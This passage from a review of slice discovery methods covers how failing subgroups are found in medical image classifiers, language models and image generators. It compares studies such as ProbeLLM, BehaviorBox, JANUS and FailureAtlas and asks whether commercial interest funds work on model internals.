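Algorithmic discovery could add groups missing from a regulator's list, but regulators would then need rules for judging the results. A manufacturer could produce or hide a gap like the one in Bissoto and colleagues' worst group by changing how heavily the clustering weighs the predictions. A regulator could more easily accept a slice that the manufacturer defined in words and then measured on new patients.

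### Do costly errors pay for a look inside the model?

Some people hope that companies will fund safety research without meaning to. They reason that a company loses money when its model fails, so it will pay for tools that examine the model's internal workings to find the cause. The same tools could then help researchers check whether a powerful model has dangerous tendencies.

The best evidence for this is investor funding. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally and sells this as a service, announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It names the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners. It says its mission is to specify exactly how AI behaves and to fix models when they go wrong, and it presents customer work as a source of feedback for that mission.

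Goodfire's *Robotics & Vision* page describes a case similar to the chest drain. The company examined EchoJEPA, a model trained on ultrasound videos of the heart, and found that ECG signal had leaked into its training data. Ultrasound recordings often show an ECG trace on the screen, so a model could in principle rely on the trace instead of the heart's motion. If EchoJEPA does this, it could fail on videos without the trace.

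The page gives no figures and doesn't report how much the leak affected the model. Investors' funding reflects what they expect customers to pay and isn't evidence that customers have benefited. Some of the page's evidence also seems to come from changing the input, since Goodfire shuffled the video frames to check that the model used motion. A developer without access to the model's internals could run a similar test by covering the ECG trace and comparing the predictions.

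#### Tools that need only predictions

A tool that examines a model's internals has to find enough errors that cheaper methods miss to justify its higher price. Suppose a model has ten kinds of failure, each costing the company $100,000. A tool that needs only the model's predictions costs $100,000 and finds seven, which saves $600,000 after its price. A tool that examines the internals costs $300,000 and finds eight, which saves $500,000. The company would profit from either, but the first is the better purchase unless the second finds all ten.

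Much of the evidence so far favours methods that use a model's outputs over methods that examine its internals. Apple's later slice discovery method, GH-ESD, combines a model's outputs with outside language and vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues tested each source of its candidate descriptions on Apple's benchmark. Descriptions that a language model wrote from a short account of the task, without seeing any data, had a precision-at-10 of 0.62, almost equal to the 0.63 of the best earlier method. Descriptions drawn from the images scored 0.21 alone, and the two sources together scored 0.73. If a language model can guess many of an object detector's failures in advance, a company has less reason to examine the detector's internals. However, the experts who defined the correct answers probably drew on the same common knowledge, so the benchmark may contain few surprising failures.

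GH-ESD produced 102 slices, compared with 3,666 from the best earlier method, which combines tags such as "occluded" and "night". An automatic judge rated 74% of GH-ESD's slices as related to a true failure, compared with 36% of the earlier method's. A company that pays engineers to check each slice would probably save more from having fewer slices to check than from a few extra points of precision.

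The same team then used a slice, found without examining the model's internal layers, to improve a bicycle detector. Retraining on all of COCO's training images with bicycles raised the detector's average precision from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person" raised it to 33.6. The team had confirmed that slice on a benchmark that includes COCO's validation photographs, so the gain may be slightly overstated if the team also measured the improvement on those photographs.

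Overton is also evidence against the argument. Engineers using it improved products mainly by correcting and adding labels, and Apple designed it so that they would not have to write neural-network code. They had full access to their models and a strong commercial interest in fixing errors, yet the paper doesn't describe anyone studying a model's embeddings to find out what it had learned. But this was in 2019, when methods for doing so were much less developed.

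#### When the predictions are not enough

A model's predictions reveal a failure only if the test data include cases that trigger it, and the internal test data for the COVID-19 networks did not. A company that can't obtain data from its customers' hospitals before launch has the same problem. This is the strongest commercial reason to look inside a model, and it matches the case that matters most for safety, where a model behaves well in every available test. However, only some of the techniques that exposed the COVID-19 shortcuts, such as saliency maps, need access to the network, while editing the images needs only the model's predictions.

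A lack of published reports is weak evidence about what companies do. Apple hid the names of its tasks and published only relative scores. Other companies may examine their models closely but treat the results as trade secrets, in which case their tools would do little for outside safety researchers. A company has little to gain from publishing a list of the patients or road scenes on which its product fails.

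Many hospitals that have to deal with a model's errors can't inspect the model itself. Aidoc gave the Geneva hospital a yes or no for each scan and a coloured map of the suspected bleed. The radiologists who audited qER didn't have its probability scores. These hospitals can still embed their scans with a separate network and look for groups where the software and the radiologists disagree, but demand for tools that need access to the model's internals has to come from the companies that build it.

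## Slice discovery applied to language models

Once doctors have labelled X-rays as showing a collapsed lung or not, a program can count a classifier's errors. Errors are harder to count in generated text, because a request to summarise a report has many acceptable answers and careful readers may disagree about a particular one. Most experiments applying slice discovery to text-generating models are small and date from 2025 and 2026.

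### What changes when the model writes text

In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of judging answers by looking for failures only on questions with a verifiable answer, which leaves out advice, essays and summaries.

Developers often use a second language model to grade open-ended answers, and the grader also makes mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. The grader catches 45 of these but also rejects 5% of the 950 good answers, or about 48. More than half of the 93 recorded errors are then good answers that the grader rejected. If the grader makes most of its mistakes on long answers, a discovery method will return "long answers" as an error slice even if the tested model does no worse on them.

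The grader's errors can be much larger than this. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, studied agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can run code. On one class of adversarial test, the success rate according to a language-model judge differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate in the code's execution record.

A prompt can also belong to many slices. For example, one question may be in Spanish, concern tax law and include a long table. Images can too, but methods such as GEORGE and PlaneSpot simplify the search by clustering one class at a time. A model that writes text has no classes to cluster within.

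In a long task, the mistake may come well before the wrong result. An agent that misreads a file in its third step may not fail until its fortieth, and an embedding of the whole transcript may barely reflect the third step. A pass or fail at the end also reveals little about what went wrong. Saban ran five models on 363 conversation tests that varied the skill and the depth of the conversation, and clustered the tests mainly by which models failed. All five models failed all 162 tests in the largest cluster, most of which were at depth six. This suggests that long conversations are hard, but it doesn't show at which turn the models went wrong or whether they went wrong for the same reason. The clusters were very distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.92, but this nearly follows from the set-up, because five pass-or-fail results allow only 32 patterns and tests with the same pattern lie almost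 at the same point.

### Earlier work on text classifiers

Slice discovery was first extended from images to text with classifiers, which, like image classifiers, choose from a fixed set of answers. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for these models and a method called Edisa. Edisa is a mixture model like Domino, but instead of using the true label as a category, it uses the difference between the label and the model's probabilities, which also captures how far off a prediction was. The researchers say this makes Edisa easier to tune.

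To explain a slice, they check which of 38 linguistic features are unusually common in it, such as negation, sentence length or the mention of a nationality. In one slice from a grammar test, every sentence had a faulty superlative that the classifier had accepted, as in "That's the most kind answer that I ever heard". Computing such features from text is much easier than finding a chest drain in an X-ray.

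Another repair that has been tried needs no retraining. It reverses the prediction for every example in an error slice. If a classifier with two possible answers is right on 30% of a slice, reversing its answers makes it right on 70%. This can't be done with a model that writes text, because there is no opposite paragraph to substitute for a wrong one.

DISCERN, which Rakesh Menon and Shashank Srivastava introduced in 2024, clusters text embeddings to find slices and has a language model describe each one in sentences (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, 2025). It then refines each description by comparing texts inside and outside the cluster, to avoid descriptions that fit most of the dataset.

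### Known failing groups, and whether clustering finds them

Stringham and colleagues investigated why an earlier attempt to teach people about a language model's weaknesses had not made them more accurate when they worked with it. They first checked whether there were weaknesses to teach by looking for topics on which at least a third of a model's answers were wrong. The topics were the 49 curriculum standards in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems each linked to one standard, and the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

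On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such group, containing 11.2% of its errors, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, containing 37.6%. So failing groups exist, at least among categories that people had already labeled. The researchers then hid the labels and tested whether automated methods could recover the groups. The simplest method, direct prompting, gives all the errors to GPT-4o and asks what they have in common. Two others, IntegrAI and mapper graphs, first cluster embeddings and then have a language model describe each cluster. A judge model scored how well the best description matched each known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

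| Tested model and data | Known groups | Direct prompting | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
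| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting beat IntegrAI in five of the seven rows and mapper graphs in four of six. It averaged 3.7 on the six rows that all three methods share, compared with 3.2 for mapper graphs and 2.9 for IntegrAI. According to the researchers, a score of 3 often means that a description omits something important. Clustering embeddings seems to add little here, although mapper graphs were clearly better on Claude 3 Sonnet's errors.

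The score measures only whether a method finds the known groups and does not penalize false descriptions. Direct prompting uses only errors, so it can't distinguish a group on which the model fails often from one that is simply common. On MMLU mathematics, every subject met the criterion, so a method could do well just by listing the subjects.

The judge model, at least, seems reliable. Its scores for the descriptions from direct prompting differed from a person's by only 0.05 points on average.

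#### Teaching people the patterns

The researchers also ran a study with 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends. Participants saw 20 MMLU questions and said whether they would use the model for each. They then learned the earlier study's descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered again. Eighteen participants predicted the model's failures better the second time, and the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009).

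Both rounds used the same questions, and no comparison group answered twice without the lesson, so some of the gain may come from practice. After the lesson, accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. So even a true description can make people less accurate if they can't tell which cases it covers.

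### Labelling a few members by hand

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) adds a person to the search for slices. In its opening example, GPT-5 wrongly answers that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because Montreal is colder. A program could look for similar questions, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south, and a person would confirm which errors belong together. The aim is to collect the whole slice with as few confirmations as possible.

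The experiment used online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The slices were groups that the dataset already marked, such as comments that mention women or Christians, or comments that drew a "disagree" reaction. The researchers trained small classifiers to recognise a slice from one of two representations inside the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One was the embedding from its second-to-last layer. The other came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of mostly zeros, so that each nonzero value is more likely to represent one nameable feature.

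These are the best results for the "disagree" slice:

| Representation | Classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Layer embedding | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The plain embedding did best, using 2% of the 12,504 available labels, but only with a neural network that needed careful tuning. With the simpler support vector machine, the sparse autoencoder was better. In both cases, labeling the comments the program was least certain about saved the most labels. Slices with typical words, such as those about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, while the "disagree" and "sad" slices hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels with the support vector machine.

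Zhang and colleagues don't report how common the "disagree" slice is. If 80% of the comments lie outside it, a program that always answers "no" would be 80% accurate. They picked the highest test-set accuracy for each set-up, which slightly inflates the results. They also don't show that the toxicity classifier does worse on any of these slices. The experiment tests how easily a developer can collect more members of a known slice, which is useful but doesn't find new slices.

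### Comparing two models instead of scoring one

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models on human-written text, without a grader, by calculating the probability each model gives to every next word. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, an average that is lower when a model predicts the text better.

BehaviorBox represents each word in context as a vector of 770 numbers. Of these, 768 are an embedding from a separate language model, Longformer, and the other two are the probabilities that the two models being compared assign to the word. The two probabilities would have little influence beside the embedding, so BehaviorBox scales them up to 70% of the vector's total magnitude. A sparse autoencoder then finds features in the vectors. A word can have several features at once, which suits text better than putting each word in one cluster. BehaviorBox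 takes the 50 words that activate each feature most strongly, drops features on which the two models barely differ, and has Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the rest.

The comparisons used about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a much worse perplexity than the original version (13.9 against 9.9), but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two, many of which were conversational. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost equal perplexity, but comparing them produced the most features, mostly related to tabs, quotation marks and other formatting.

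The gaps on these features are partly a result of the method, which sorts words by the two probabilities and keeps the groups with a large difference, much as Bissoto and colleagues' clustering sorted X-rays by the model's prediction. Text that the models wrote provides more independent evidence. Tjuatja and Neubig took eight strings from the features that separated Llama 2 13B from OLMo 2 13B and counted them in 500 texts from each model. Six of the eight were significantly more common in the output of the model that had predicted them better. This shows a real difference in behaviour, but writing fewer tabs isn't a failure, and developers still have to decide which differences matter.

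### Grouping failures by kind

A prompt's embedding mostly reflects its topic. A model may fail on two algebra questions for different reasons, or fail on an algebra question and a legal question because it ignored a "not" in both. Huang and colleagues therefore have a language model describe what went wrong in each answer, then embed the question and this description together.

ProbeLLM starts from benchmark questions and writes new ones, either on new topics or as small variations on questions that a model got wrong. It clusters the failures and describes each cluster using a few typical failures and a few at its edge, pairing each failure with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. These pairs resemble the counterexamples that Johnson and colleagues recommended, so they should make overly broad descriptions less likely.

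The search found 10 to 19 clusters for each of four models, compared with two to six for the original benchmarks. But in a separate test of five models, 32% to 51% of the failures belonged to no cluster. The error rates also don't estimate how often a model fails in use, because the search was designed to move towards questions the model would get wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got 86% of the generated MMLU-style questions wrong. Fine-tuning two models on the failures improved their performance on error-prone questions and left it about the same on ordinary ones. Most of the gain came from the first 150 to 200 examples.

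Saban groups benchmark tasks by which models fail them. He gathered results for 18 models on 2,664 tasks and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model had failed. Clustering by text embedding alone left 45% of these tasks outside any cluster, and only 40% of the clusters mixed tasks from different benchmarks. Clustering mostly by pass/fail patterns left out 3% of the tasks, and 87% of the clusters were mixed. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that text alone is a poor guide to how models fail.

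However, he says that he chose the weights by silhouette score, yet his preferred setting scored 0.12 and another scored 0.28. More than half of the entries in the table of passes and failures were missing, and he filled them with each model's average. A pattern of passes and failures may also reflect little more than question difficulty, since weak models fail the same hard questions.

Employees of Meta, Tencent and Patronus AI, where Saban works, wrote or co-wrote some of the studies in this section. These studies used public datasets and purpose-built tests rather than customers' conversations, so none describes a slice that a company found in live use and then fixed.

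### Decoys that estimate false findings

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses decoys to estimate how many of the gaps found in a search through many groups are due to chance. Decoys are fake groups that can have no real connection to the errors.

The JANUS procedure starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", which an auditor must fix before seeing the errors. JANUS then splits the examples into a discovery half and a holdout half. In the discovery half, it computes the gap in error rate between examples with a property and those without it. To make a decoy, it shuffles a real property's yes and no labels at random among the examples. The decoy has the same size as the real group, so its gap shows what chance alone can produce at that size.

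JANUS then looks for a threshold that few decoys pass:

estimated false share = (decoys that pass / all decoys) × (real properties tested / real properties that pass)

Suppose an auditor tests 10 properties against 200 decoys, and 6 properties and 10 decoys have a gap of at least 25 points. Then 5% of the decoys pass, so about 0.5 of the 10 real properties would pass by chance. The estimated share of false passes is 0.5 / 6, or about 8%. JANUS picks the lowest threshold that keeps this share at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a gap of at least 10 points, in the same direction, in the holdout half.

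#### What the audits found

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task whose difficulty they controlled. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. Its error rate was 65% when the answer needed three lookups instead of one, and 7.5% otherwise. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of them versions of this pattern. In one of the errors, the model gave the vendor's code, the result of the first lookup, so the researchers could see where it had stopped.

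On two public benchmarks of questions about long texts, JANUS did not confirm any slices. In the same data, SliceLine, the search over recorded attributes described earlier, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on one benchmark and 85% to 93% on the other. A developer might well have tried to fix these groups, but a separate analysis of the second benchmark shows why that could have been a mistake. Of 34 properties, 20 had a gap of at least 10 points in the discovery half. Only one stood out from the decoys, and its gap fell from 36 points in the discovery half to 5 in the holdout half.

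The failure to confirm anything is weak evidence that the groups were false. In simulations, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time, and it needed a gap of 36 to 47 points to succeed about 80% of the time. The samples had only 115 to 160 questions.

The decoys also gave no advantage over established methods. A standard permutation test, corrected for the number of properties, selected the same six properties and found nothing on the benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of runs on the second benchmark, compared with 1.4% for the standard method. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the rate of false reports by more than half.

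#### Applying the idea to clusters

JANUS can't check embedding clusters directly if the clustering has already used the errors. A developer could instead shuffle the errors among the examples, rerun the whole discovery method and record the worst cluster's error rate, repeating this many times to see how high that rate gets by chance. For example, if a model is wrong on 20% of 1,000 prompts and they are split into 25 equal clusters without using the errors, the worst cluster will have an error rate of about 32% by chance, so a real cluster at 32% would not be evidence of a weakness. The test works as well for X-rays as for text.

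### Image generators

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that image generators fail to depict. The researchers combined 758 objects with up to two of 437 attributes, such as a colour or a style, and asked two versions of Stable Diffusion for 25 images of each combination they tested. A vision-language model chose the best description of each image from several options. A combination counted as an error slice if fewer than 80% of these choices matched the request. If a generator failed on "dog", the program skipped "jumping dog".

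The program found about 247,000 error slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 440,000 in the newer SDXL Turbo. The higher count doesn't mean that SDXL Turbo is worse, because the program tested twice as many combinations on it. SDXL Turbo failed on 12% of the single objects, compared with 21% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the program skipped fewer of its combinations.

Chance and grading errors also inflate both totals. A generator that succeeds 85% of the time on some object would fall below 80% in about 16% of tests with 25 images. With hundreds of thousands of combinations, many near the cut-off will be misclassified. Chen and colleagues linked some failures to concepts scarce in the training images, but caution that adding more images may not fully fix them.

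### What carries over from images

| Finding from images | Evidence on language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Averages hide failing groups | Models fail often on some school mathematics standards | Tested |
| Searching many groups exaggerates gaps | A 36-point gap shrank to 5 points on new questions | Tested |
| Faulty labels create false slices | A judge disagreed with the record by 73 points or more | Tested in part |
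| Training on a slice's examples can help | Fine-tuning on ProbeLLM's failures | Tested once |
| Several failures are harder to find than one | No link between scores and the number of failing groups | Tested, with a different result |
| The best embedding depends on the kind of failure | No comparison of own and external embeddings on the same failures | Analogy |
| Coherent slices can support false claims | No direct test | Analogy |

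Stringham and colleagues' result on several failures is weak, because the rows in their comparison differ in model and data as well as in the number of groups. Which embeddings to use is a more open question. Zhang and colleagues compared two representations from inside one model, while BehaviorBox and ProbeLLM use only external ones. Konforti and colleagues' objection to using one model to describe another's failures on images also applies to language models. The describing model has no access to how the tested model reached its answer, so its explanation can be plausible but wrong.

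The best reason to expect slice discovery to work on language models is that developers can create new test cases quickly and cheaply. A developer can check a description such as "questions that compare the latitude of two cities" by writing 40 new questions in an afternoon, whereas a hospital needs more patients to check one such as "X-rays without a drain". ProbeLLM spent less than $0.10 on each test case, so 40 would cost under $4. This makes it much easier to catch false claims like those that coherent slices led students to make in the study of broccoli and giraffes.

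There are also good reasons to doubt that embedding-based slice discovery suits language models. Sohoni and colleagues' argument that failing groups must differ in the model's embedding assumes that all images in a class have the same right answer, but each prompt has its own. "What is 17 × 24?" and "What is 17 × 26?" may have nearly the same embedding, and a model may get only one of them right. Direct prompting also did about as well as clustering, or better, in most of the comparisons, so a good way to check proposed failures may matter more than embeddings. Developers replace language models often, so a list of slices can go out of date before anyone has finished checking it. GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly on five groups, and GPT-4o did badly on only one.
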